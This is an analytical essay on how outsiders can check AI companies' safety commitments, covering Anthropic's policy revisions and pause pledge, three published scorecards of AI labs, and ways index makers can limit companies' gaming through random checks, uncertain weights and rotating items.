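Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But that warning was much less prominent than the policy's promise.

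Anthropic mainly replies that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They describe three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, because a lab that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

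This reply holds only if a pause would change so little. Williams and Freund also say that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. If so, the lab would give up its lead for a better chance of rules that bind everyone, though nobody knows how large that chance is. Every lab can also make the same argument about its rivals, so all of them could carry on even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.

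Competition also doesn't explain some of the omissions. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. These promises would barely slow it down. Williams and Freund add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it seems to.

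The other reply is that a threshold can be more precise than current science supports. Anthropic said in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that nobody could yet predict confidently how far a model was from a threshold. A lab that fixed a test years ahead might have to stop because a harmless model failed it, or might continue with a dangerous model that passed. This is a good argument against fixing the test forever, but a lab can still say who will choose the next test and when.

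A tracker can help distinguish corrections from changes made to avoid a threshold by recording whether each revision tightens or loosens the policy and how close the lab was to the old threshold at the time. Anthropic's revisions since February have both tightened and loosened its policy. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose when it removes material from public risk reports, but it also let the company show the complete reports to as few as 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff.

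The tracker can also ask the lab to judge its next few models by both the old threshold and the new one. If none of them crosses the old threshold, the revision has not yet excused the lab from anything. If one does, readers can see what the lab avoided and decide whether its reasons for the revision were good enough.

### Honest vagueness and useful vagueness

A lab may write a vague condition because it can't yet write a more precise one, or because it wants to decide later what the condition meant. One way to tell which is to check whether the lab has set a schedule for defining the missing terms. For example, a lab that does not yet know how to measure dangerous autonomy can promise to publish a draft test by March, invite outside criticism and adopt a final version by June. If March passes with no draft and no explanation, it seems more likely that the lab kept the condition vague so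 it could choose the meaning later.

Hassabis's plan does something like this by setting a year-end target for a body that would write the tests. Anthropic has partly done it too. It set a goal of launching ambitious security research projects, launched them by April 2026, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. For the "highly capable" threshold, however, it says only that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible". It could easily set a date for doing so.

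An evaluator can also check how the lab treats doubtful cases while the terms remain vague. A lab that goes ahead in those cases benefits from delaying a clear definition, while one that holds back has a reason to provide it. The lab could also let someone else decide doubtful cases in the meantime, so that it can't choose the meaning that suits it.

### A vague condition rewritten

Anthropic's pledge from June could be rewritten as follows. The names, numbers and dates are only illustrations.

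| Part | The pledge in June 2026 | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Other developers at or near the frontier slow down or pause | At least three of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI stop all training runs above 10²⁷ operations |
| Measure | "In a verifiable manner" | Inspectors check chip-use records at each company's data centres every month |
| Judge | Not stated | A panel of five named experts, none of whom a lab pays or appoints, decides by majority |
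| Required action | "Slow down or temporarily pause" | Anthropic stops its own runs above the same limit |
| Deadline | Not stated | Within 14 days of the panel's decision |
| Terms for ending it | Not stated | The pause ends after 180 days unless the panel extends it |
| Competitor clause | Other developers must also stop | Anthropic may resume early only if the panel finds that fewer than three of the four are still paused |
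| Right to amend | Not stated | Anthropic gives 90 days' notice and changes nothing once the panel has begun an assessment |

The new version would also be more likely to apply. If each of the four rivals is 70% likely to stop, independently of the others, there is a 24% chance that all four stop and a 65% chance that at least three do. If there is also a 70% chance that the panel and inspectors exist, the overall chance that the new version applies is about 46%.

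Anthropic could reasonably object that the list leaves out Chinese developers, who might take the lead during the pause. It could add them and say openly that this makes a pause less likely. It could also promise that if no panel exists by June 30, 2027, it will publish what it did to help set one up and the obstacles it met, which would give it an obligation to fulfill even if its rivals never agree. A critic might still think the panel had made a bad decision, but critics and supporters would agree on whether it had made one and on the date by which Anthropic had to stop.

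## Scoring many companies against a published list

Evaluators comparing a dozen labs can't analyze every promise clause by clause, so many rely on an index. Publishing the list of indicators lets readers check the scores, but it also lets labs see exactly what they have to do, or appear to do, to gain a point.

### How conduct becomes points

Suppose an index maker wants to know whether labs protect their models from theft. Outsiders can't inspect the defences, so the index maker instead checks whether each lab has published a description of them. A scorer looks for the description, gives the lab a 1 or a 0, and adds this to the lab's other points. On theft, the total measures only whether the lab has published a description, though readers may take it as a measure of how well the lab behaves.

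An indicator is *easy to game* if an insincere lab gives up less to satisfy it than the point is worth to the lab. Indicators about signatures and documents are often easy to game because a lab can sign or write something without changing what it does. Gaming is easier still when evaluators rely on evidence that the lab itself publishes, or when they use yes-or-no scoring, which gives a minimal statement that qualifies as much credit as a thorough one.

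A total score can hide differences between labs when some indicators are easier to satisfy than others. For example, an index might have ten equally weighted indicators, six easy and four hard. One lab satisfies only the six easy ones. Another satisfies all four hard ones but has completed the paperwork for only two of the easy ones. Both score 6 out of 10. If the index maker published separate subtotals for easy and hard indicators, the first lab would have 6 out of 6 and 0 out of 4, and the second would have 2 out of 6 and 4 out of 4.

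Three projects show how much a scorecard depends on its design. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their 2023 promises to the White House. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored how much companies disclose about their models and about how people use them. The transparency index shares two researchers and much of its method with the study by Wang and colleagues.

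| | White House study (2025) | AI Safety Index (Summer 2026) | Transparency index (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 9 | 13 |
| Indicators | 30 | 37 | 100 |
| Scoring | Yes or no | Letter grades from seven experts | Yes or no |
| Evidence | Only what companies published | Public sources, including journalism, and a company survey | Reports by the companies, or public material that the researchers gathered |
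| Average | 53% | 1.27 out of 4.3 | 40.7 out of 100 |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 2.66 | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Mistral, 0.33 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording. A company got a point only if the researchers found a document it had published by the end of 2024 showing that it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because companies then "control their scores" by choosing what to publish, but that control also makes the scores a weak test of sincerity.

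A zero under this rule can mean that the company did nothing, that it acted without publishing anything, or that the researchers missed the document. Only one of the eight promises was about reporting to the public, so a company could score zero on the others and still have kept them. Searches also miss a lot. When Wan and colleagues compared their own searches with those of an AI agent, the agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company, but on an average of 8 it missed information that the researchers had found.

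The average score was 53% in the conference version of the paper. The figure differs between versions, so anyone who cites it should say which one they used. OpenAI scored 83% because the researchers found evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored 13%, partly because it joined in July 2024, a year after OpenAI, and had only five months to produce evidence.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files someone would have to steal to copy a trained model. The average score across the three indicators was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. But some of those 11 largely do not develop models, and a company that does might not disclose its defences, to avoid helping thieves.

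The transparency index later tested the excuse of secrecy by asking companies to disclose their measures against theft. Eight of its 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of the disclosures. The results suggest that some companies with a zero had defences they could safely have described. They do not show that security improved, because the two studies covered different companies and used different questions.

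The scoring also allows a company to get 90% without any evidence of protecting its model weights, because only three of the 30 indicators cover that, while seven cover public reporting. Supporting efforts to help citizens understand AI counts for as much as a programme for detecting insider threats. Meta scored zero on securing weights but at least 60% overall. Its zero has an innocent explanation, since Meta has released the weights of its leading models, although the promise was about unreleased weights.

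OpenAI's score of 83% therefore shows that the company documented much of what it promised. The score does not show how much of this OpenAI would have done without the promise, or whether OpenAI would continue if a launch were at stake. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did for each commitment six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitment changed anything.

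### The AI Safety Index and its survey

The Future of Life Institute relies much more on judgement. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew. The experts could weight the indicators however they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area scores.

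This discretion helps with indicators that a company can satisfy with little effort. Five of the index's ten indicators on information sharing concern whether a company signed, endorsed or filled in a document: a G7 questionnaire, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul pledge, the institute's own survey, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

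Z.ai, a Chinese lab, signed the Seoul pledge and answered the survey, and its chief executive signed the superintelligence statement. A simple count would put Z.ai ahead of Meta, with three out of five to Meta's two. But Meta has published the safety framework that the Seoul pledge calls for, and Z.ai has not. The experts gave Z.ai a D− for safety frameworks and Meta a C−. One expert dismissed the signed commitments of companies without frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference".

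The disadvantage is that outsiders can't reconstruct a grade, because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential. A reader can't tell whether a company's C reflects one serious failure or several small ones. A lab that wants to improve can't tell which change would raise its grade, though this also makes it harder for labs to target individual points.

The survey had 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, and they took the top five places in the index. More responsible labs may be more likely to answer, but answering also helps a lab's grade, because it satisfies one of the indicators and gives the experts evidence for others.

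The direct benefit of answering is small. If the experts weighted everything equally, answering would account for a tenth of one of the six areas, or one sixtieth of the overall grade, which is about 0.07 on a scale that goes up to 4.3. That could have decided fifth place, since Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, scored 0.87, but it is too small to explain why Anthropic scored three times as much as either.

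The evidence that Anthropic has put most of its safety framework into practice is Anthropic's own answer to the survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

Tegmark, the institute's chair, thinks that taking part "shows that they care". But companies may also answer because they care about their reputation. Suppose that 90% of labs that care about safety would answer the survey, and so would 60% of labs that care only about their reputation. An evaluator who thought a lab equally likely to be either kind should then raise the estimated probability that it cares about safety from 50% to 60% if it answers, and lower it to 20% if it does not.

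Even that may be too harsh on labs that stay silent. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the transparency index, and only seven agreed to prepare a report. One of the others said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. In at least one case, taking part was a poor guide to how open a company was. Anthropic did not prepare a report but scored 46, higher than Meta, which prepared one and scored 31.

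What a lab says in its answers is better evidence than the fact that it answered. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to report serious incidents to any outside body. It was also the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use of the model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. A lab that only wanted a better grade could have left these questions blank or answered them vaguely. OpenAI's answers are evidence that it was candid, though not that it will change either practice.

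### Reading the series 37, 58, 40

The transparency index is one of the few measures of AI companies that cover several years. Its average was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 (40.69, rounded down). Much of both the rise and the fall had causes other than changes in how open the industry was.

The researchers used the same 100 indicators in 2024 as in 2023, but they collected the information differently. In 2023, they searched for public material on ten companies. The next year, 14 companies submitted their own reports, which could include facts they had never published. On average, a company revealed something new on 16.6 indicators. If every one of these disclosures earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, not far above the 2023 average of 37.

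Most of the rise therefore seems to come from disclosures that the index prompted. The public did learn from them, since several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their leading models. But the rise is poor evidence that companies were becoming more open on their own initiative. Some of the new information was also easy to give, such as several companies' statements that they had not used human labour to create training data.

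The fall in 2025 is more complicated because the indicators, the companies and the reporting all changed at once. The researchers kept only nine indicators the same, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Many of the new versions are stricter. A company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. It also has to publish the code and the prompts to get credit for an evaluation that outsiders can repeat.

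Other indicators became easier. The researchers now ask about a company's five largest sources of data instead of all of them. They also give a point to a company that says it lacks a piece of information and names whoever has it. This is fair to a developer that rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, but it also lets a company earn a point without anyone learning the figure.

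Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2025 edition added four more: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. These four averaged only 21.5.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Above 66 | 66 | Slight fall | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
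| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |

(Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only the figures in the table fit their overall average.)

Seven of the nine companies scored lower in 2025. Without AI21 Labs, the average fell 6 points, from about 53 to 47. The headline average fell 17 points, so roughly 11 points of that drop come from scoring different companies.

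Even the smaller drop is mostly due to two companies. Meta and Mistral lost 66 points between them, while the other six gained an average of about 3. Meta, Mistral and OpenAI scored much lower, IBM and Writer scored much higher, and the rest slipped a little, so a journalist would be wrong to report that AI companies became a third less transparent.

Who prepared Mistral's report may explain part of its fall. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that left the writing to the researchers. The companies that wrote their own may be more open, so Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log. Writing a report should make no difference on these indicators. Companies that wrote reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others satisfied 3.5. The companies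 that wrote reports do seem more open, but not by enough to explain a doubling of the score. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the work of writing the report.

All the companies could also respond to the researchers about their first scores, and this stage raised the average by almost 10 points. Anthropic took part extensively even though it had not written a report, which may be one reason its score barely changed.

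Some companies did disclose less, most clearly when they stopped answering a question that had stayed the same. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta had previously given both the type and the number of chips it used, but in 2025 it gave only the type. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, its leading model at the time.

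Some score changes are ambiguous even when the questions stay the same. Mistral lost a point because its leading model was no longer one that anyone could download. The index scores only one model per company, so Mistral could have lost the point while still releasing other models openly. The change matters to anyone who wants to use Mistral's best model, but it reflects what Mistral sells as well as what it discloses.

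For the other 91 indicators, nobody can say how much of the fall came from stricter questions and how much from companies saying less. Researchers could narrow this down by scoring both years' reports on each list. Both comparisons would be biased, because companies write their reports to answer that year's questions. The 2024 reports would score too low on the 2025 list, making the fall seem too small, and the 2025 reports would score too low on the 2024 list, making it seem too large. The real change probably lies between the two results. If both showed a fall, the evidence that companies disclosed less would be much stronger.

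### Why large labs end up in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported safety organisation. In the 2025 transparency index, they scored between 31 and 46, well below the top three companies and well above the bottom three. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. They have no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

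If this explanation is right, a large lab will start with the easiest disclosures and stop once it is safely away from the bottom. The pattern of points fits this prediction. All 13 companies published terms of use and a log of changes to their models. Anthropic earned every point for its rules on acceptable use and none for disclosing the computing power behind its model. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what went into building a model. The two labs also got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators.

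But large labs have more to lose from some disclosures. Several developers face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and a detailed list of sources could help the plaintiffs. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. The large labs also have the staff to write thorough usage policies, which earn points in another part of the index.

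Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to companies' own choices, citing IBM, which earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model. IBM, however, sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know what data a model learned from, so it advertises its models as trustworthy. Its score proves that a company can disclose all this and stay in business, but not that OpenAI could do so at the same cost.

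Where the large labs rank also depends on the list. In the White House study, the six highest scorers were these five companies and Microsoft, the forum's other member at the time. That list gives more weight to reports and policies, and two of its indicators are about a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information. An evaluator who saw only one of these studies could conclude that forum members were the most responsible companies in the industry or that they were average, depending on the study.

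If labs only want to avoid the bottom of the index, those just above the weakest companies should disclose more when the weakest improve. When weak companies join, the large labs can disclose less without falling to the bottom. Future editions could test this theory. In 2025, four low scorers joined and all five large labs' scores fell, which fits the theory, but stricter indicators would also have lowered their scores.

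### Disclosure that a score buys

Even when a lab discloses information only to raise its score on an index, the public gets the information. IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final round of pretraining. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the researchers' sample answers, which could look like gaming, but economists can use the cost figures whatever IBM's motive was. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and its customers know more about its models as a result.

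This reply is nearly a complete defence of a transparency index, as long as the disclosures are true and specific. It works less well for a test of sincerity. If openness helps IBM win customers, its score of 95 is good evidence that it will stay open while customers value openness, but little evidence of what it would do if openness started to lose it business.

A company that discloses information only to earn points may also stop once the information no longer counts. Evaluators can check for this by seeing which companies still publish answers to the questions that the researchers dropped when they overhauled the list in 2025. A company that still does probably has a reason other than the score. One that stopped at once may have been disclosing for the score, or it may have dropped a figure that nobody used. Asking people whether they relied on the figure would help evaluators tell which.

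Finally, a lab can truthfully disclose a policy that it doesn't follow. The transparency index gives a point for disclosing a policy that protects whistleblowers. The AI Safety Index has separate indicators for how openly a company publishes such a policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality, but that the experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Index makers can check other disclosures against conduct in the same way. For example, they can compare a published rule on outside testing with the dates when testers had access, provided that someone other than the lab can confirm those dates.

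## Deciding how much of the test to reveal

Evaluators can withhold part of a test until scoring is over. This makes the test harder to game, because a lab that doesn't know which questions will be used has to prepare for every possible one. But withholding also prevents labs from improving on criteria they don't know about, and prevents readers from checking a score until they learn how the evaluator reached it.

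An evaluator has roughly five choices, which it can also combine.

| Choice | What labs know beforehand | How a lab might game it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Every item and its weight | Do the minimum on each item | A pass soon loses value as evidence |
| Publish principles but not items | The areas that matter, such as protection against theft | Guess the items from last year's results | Labs can dispute what a principle requires |
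| Draw items at random | The full list, but not which items will count | Prepare most of the list and hope | Luck affects the result |
| Rotate some items around a stable core | The core and the general areas | Concentrate on the core | Only the core is comparable from year to year |
| Seal the scoring rules and open them afterwards | That fixed rules exist | Obtain a leak | Labs learn the details too late to act on them |

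### A random check of five areas

Suppose an evaluator lists 20 things a lab should be ready to do, such as respond to a theft of its model or give outside testers the final version. A lab is ready to do 15 of them. The evaluator has time to check five and passes the lab only if it is ready to do all five.

If the tracker announces the five and they are all among the 15, the lab always passes. If some aren't, the lab can prepare those and ignore the rest. But if the tracker draws the five at random without announcing them, the lab's chance of passing is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17 × 11/16, or about 19%.

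| Areas in which the lab is ready | Chance of passing a random check of five |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 15 | 19% |
| 18 | 55% |
| 19 | 75% |
| 20 | 100% |

A lab that is ready in 19 areas still fails one time in four, which is too harsh for a published verdict. The tracker could instead report how many of the five areas the lab passed. A lab that is ready in 15 would most often pass four (44% of the time) or three (29%). Five areas are too few to rank two similar labs, but repeated draws provide more evidence. If the lab that is ready in 15 never fixes its weak areas, it has less than a 1% chance of passing all five in each of three separate draws.

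The draw works only if the lab can't prepare after it. If a tracker draws five areas and then gives the lab a month to respond, the lab can spend that month preparing for just those five. It is better to ask for records that already existed on the day of the draw, such as dated test reports or minutes of a security exercise.

### When announcing the test works better

Keeping a test's content secret can also weaken the incentive to comply. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school exams to the policing of speed limits. If police have few patrols and hide them along a long road, the risk of a fine may be too small to slow anyone down. If they announce where they will be, drivers at least slow down there. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated when people find it hard to comply. For students who find learning hard, this means announcing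 exactly what the exam will cover.

The same thing can happen with the tracker's 20 areas. Suppose passing is worth $50m to a lab that cares only about its reputation and starts with nothing prepared. If each area costs $2m to prepare, a random check leads the lab to prepare all 20 for $40m. If each area costs $4m, preparing all 20 would cost $80m, more than passing is worth. Preparing only some of them is no better, because the chance of passing falls so quickly with each area left out. The lab therefore prepares none of them.

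| Cost of preparing an area | Areas prepared if the tracker announces five | Areas prepared if the tracker draws five |
|---|---|---|
| $2m | 5 | 20 |
| $4m | 5 | 0 |

A tracker who mainly wants the second lab to become safer should therefore name the five most important areas. But a tracker who wants to know whether labs are sincere would learn little from this, because both labs would prepare those five areas and pass, just like a lab that had prepared all 20 out of conviction. The random check would at least expose the lab that did nothing.

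Evaluators with a small staff can also concentrate their effort on some areas without announcing which ones in advance. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that police who want to minimise crime may do best with intermittent periods of intense surveillance. An index maker with three researchers could choose one area at random each year and investigate it thoroughly, instead of looking briefly at all 20.

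### Keeping the weights uncertain

An evaluator can publish every item without revealing how much each one will count. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended something similar for civil service exams in 1830, reasoning that candidates who can't tell which part of a subject will come up have to learn all of it.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses when keeping incentives uncertain reduces gaming. In its model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer announces fixed rates of pay for each task, the worker can concentrate on the easier one. Offering a choice of pay schemes doesn't solve this, at least when pay rises linearly with measured performance. If the employer instead decides at random which task will earn more, and the worker doesn't know the result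 while working, a worker who dislikes risk will divide the effort more evenly.

For example, suppose a lab has $10m to spend on two areas. Each point on the test costs $1m in security and $1.25m in outside testing. If the two areas count equally, the lab will spend everything on security, because points are cheaper there. Now suppose the evaluator will toss a coin after the deadline to decide which area counts. Spending everything on security gives the lab either 10 points or none, an average of 5. Splitting the money to score equally in both areas guarantees about 4.4 points.

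When the weights are uncertain, a lab that badly wants to avoid a zero will split its money, but one that cares only about its average score will still spend it all on security. The transparency index paper conjectures that large labs mainly want to avoid an especially low rank. If so, uncertain weights should work well on them.

The drawback is that the worker dislikes the risk, so in the model the employer has to pay more to get the worker to accept it. An index maker doesn't pay labs, but a lab that dislikes the risk can refuse to answer the survey. Ederer and colleagues also find that some open scheme is always better when the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, when the worker hardly minds risk, or when the employer doesn't much need balanced effort. An evaluator who cares far more about security than about anything else, for example, should say so.

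Law school rankings show how full openness can lead to gaming. The magazine U.S. News published the exact weights it used, and schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their median test scores and by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates. In 2010, the magazine signalled that it would no longer fully disclose key details of its method.

Publishing only principles creates a similar uncertainty. Legal scholars whom Ederer and colleagues cite argue that vague standards can make tax rules harder to game and encourage the parties to a contract to respect its spirit. But a lab can also use vagueness to defend itself, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and called the wording of its own framework ambiguous. An evaluator who publishes only principles should therefore privately write down a detailed interpretation of them before scoring, so that neither side can invent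 a convenient one later.

### Giving manipulable evidence less weight

Evaluators can also publish the test but give less weight to the parts that are easy to manipulate. Two papers by the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik explain why this can help and how much to reduce the weight.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can do more to impress. An observer sees only the combined result. As the rewards for impressing rise, the observer learns more about people's ability to game and less about their natural behaviour. Adding observers can make this worse for existing ones. For example, if insurers and investors start to rely on a safety index, labs will have more reason to game it, and journalists who already used it may learn less from it.

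Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, then ask how an evaluator should respond to gaming. Suppose an evaluator estimates the quality of labs' practices from their safety documents. Assume that labs vary as much in their ability to game as in the quality of their practices, that the two are unrelated, and that labs game more when the documents count for more.

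If an evaluator gave the documents no weight, labs would have no reason to game them, and a lab whose documents scored 10 points above average would have practices 10 points better than average. An evaluator who noticed this might give the documents full weight, but labs would then game them so much that the same 10 points would indicate practices only 5 points better. If the evaluator then halved the weight, labs would game less, and the 10 points would indicate practices 8 points better. After enough adjustments, the evaluator would settle on a weight of about 0.68, at which 10 points on the documents earn a lab 6.8 points of credit and indicate practices 6.8 points better.

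The evaluator does better still by committing to a weight of about 0.59 on the documents. Labs then game less, so 10 more points on the documents indicate practice that is about 7.4 points better, but the evaluator gives credit for only 5.9.

| Weight on documents | Credit for 10 extra points | What the 10 points really indicate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.32 |
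| 0.59 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.29 |

(The last column is scaled so that ignoring the documents altogether would give an error of 1.)

Setting the weight slightly below 0.68 helps because underweighting the evidence a little loses the evaluator almost no accuracy, while every reduction makes gaming less worthwhile. But once the scores are in, the evaluator will be tempted to raise the weight to 0.74 to match the evidence. If labs expect this, they will game more from the start. The evaluator therefore has to announce the lower weight and keep to it even when it looks too low.

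The gain in this example is modest, about 9% of the error. It can be much larger if the labs with the worst practices are the best at gaming. In the most extreme cases that Frankel and Kartik consider, an evaluator who keeps adjusting the weight does hardly better than one who ignores the evidence, while one who commits to a fixed weight gets almost everything right.

This advice is for evaluators whom labs take seriously. A blogger whom no lab reads would gain nothing by giving the documents a low weight, because labs would do just as much gaming. The same is true of a small index if a more influential one gives the documents full weight.

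The models also assume that the evaluator doesn't value the ability to game, but that ability is sometimes correlated with something useful. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper about Brazil, compares similar students who took the same standardised test, either as a low-stakes check on schools or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthy students preparing for it. But the high-stakes scores also better predicted how students later did at university.

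Something similar could be true of labs if the people who write thorough security policies are also good at running security. It is less likely to be true of sincerity, because an insincere lab can also have a skilled policy team. Index makers could test this by checking whether labs with better documents later keep more of their promises.

### Known schedules and known targets

Air pollution monitoring is a good example of how people respond to a predictable test. Under the Clean Air Act, some places in the United States monitor their air only once every six days, on a regular cycle. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data and found that the air in these places was significantly worse on unmonitored days.

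The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and the city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the places with the largest gaps tended to have more wood-product manufacturing and mining.

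Running a monitor every day would remove the schedule, but its operator could still shut it down. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One remedy they assess is remote sensing, which doesn't depend on the local operator.

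An index that collects evidence up to a fixed date gives labs a similar schedule. A lab could publish a policy or invite outside testers just before the deadline and relax afterwards. To detect this, an evaluator can save copies of each lab's policies on random days throughout the year and ask testers when they had access. A burst of activity before the deadline is weak evidence of gaming, since honest labs also work to deadlines. Repeatedly withdrawing access or loosening a policy soon after the scores came out would be more suspicious.

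Health targets in England are a more mixed case. From 2001 to 2005, the government gave each National Health Service trust a public rating of zero to three stars. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this as naming and shaming. A small number of targets mattered most. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the system to Soviet planning, which also worked at first, and argues that the system used part of performance to represent the whole and assumed that gaming didn't matter.

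The targets seem to have helped reduce waiting times. An account of Bevan's work by LSE, the London university where he taught, quotes Nicholas Timmins's judgement that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily" in England. LSE was promoting the influence of its own research, so the quotation is weaker evidence than an independent study would be. Some hospitals gamed the targets by keeping patients waiting in ambulances outside, but other patients may well have been treated sooner.

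Patients benefit from a short wait whatever the hospital's motive. Similarly, an evaluator can safely announce a requirement to report serious accidents, because the public benefits from an accurate report even if the lab only wants a better score. The case for keeping an item secret until the test is stronger when the item matters mainly as a sign of something else. If a lab sets up a safety committee only to score better on an index, and the committee never changes a decision, the public doesn't benefit.

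In 2004, Bevan and Hood suggested making the assessment of hospitals more random, even if that made it less transparent. They compared this to an exam with unseen questions, where the safest approach is to study the whole syllabus. This was a proposal, so the English experience is evidence about announced targets but not about whether random ones would have done better.

### Random checks and inspectors' judgement

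Random checks can also waste effort. In an experiment in India reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, and required it to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants complied only slightly more than before.

Duflo and colleagues thought the extra inspections had little effect because they were poorly targeted. When the regulator was free to choose, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Some of these could get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. The researchers used the results to model the system and estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

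AI evaluators can use their judgement in the same way. In the example with 20 areas, the lab with five weak areas passes five random checks 19% of the time. Suppose the tracker instead chooses two areas that look doubtful, perhaps because former employees have complained about them, and draws the other three at random. If each suspicion has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the other, the lab's chance of passing falls to about 6%.

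Choosing which areas to check would achieve nothing if the tracker's suspicions were no better than chance, and it would also let the tracker search harder for faults at a lab it disliked. The tracker should therefore choose the same number of areas at every lab, write down its reasons before looking, and report the chosen and random checks separately. Only the random checks give a fair estimate of how ready the lab is overall, because the tracker picked the other areas for looking weak.

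### A stable core with changing items

Replacing most of an index's items at once makes scores hard to compare over time, as happened with the transparency index in 2025, but never changing the items gives labs years to learn them. A compromise is to keep, say, 12 core items the same each year and replace another eight.

Evaluators can also use the changing items to check scores on the core. Suppose most labs score about 10 percentage points lower on the new items than on the core because the new items are unfamiliar. If one lab gets 90% on the core and 50% on the new items, its gap is 30 points wider than usual, and the lab may have prepared for the test instead of improving its practices.

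The gap could have innocent explanations too. Each of the eight new items is worth 12.5 points, so two or three unlucky questions could account for most of the extra gap. The lab may also have focused on the core items because it agreed they were the most important. A wide gap several years in a row, on different new items each time, would be much harder to explain innocently.

The core should contain items that protect people whatever the lab's motive, such as reporting serious accidents. Announcing these items also helps small labs that lack the resources to prepare for everything. Evaluators can then use the changing items to test whether a lab also keeps promises it didn't expect anyone to check that year.

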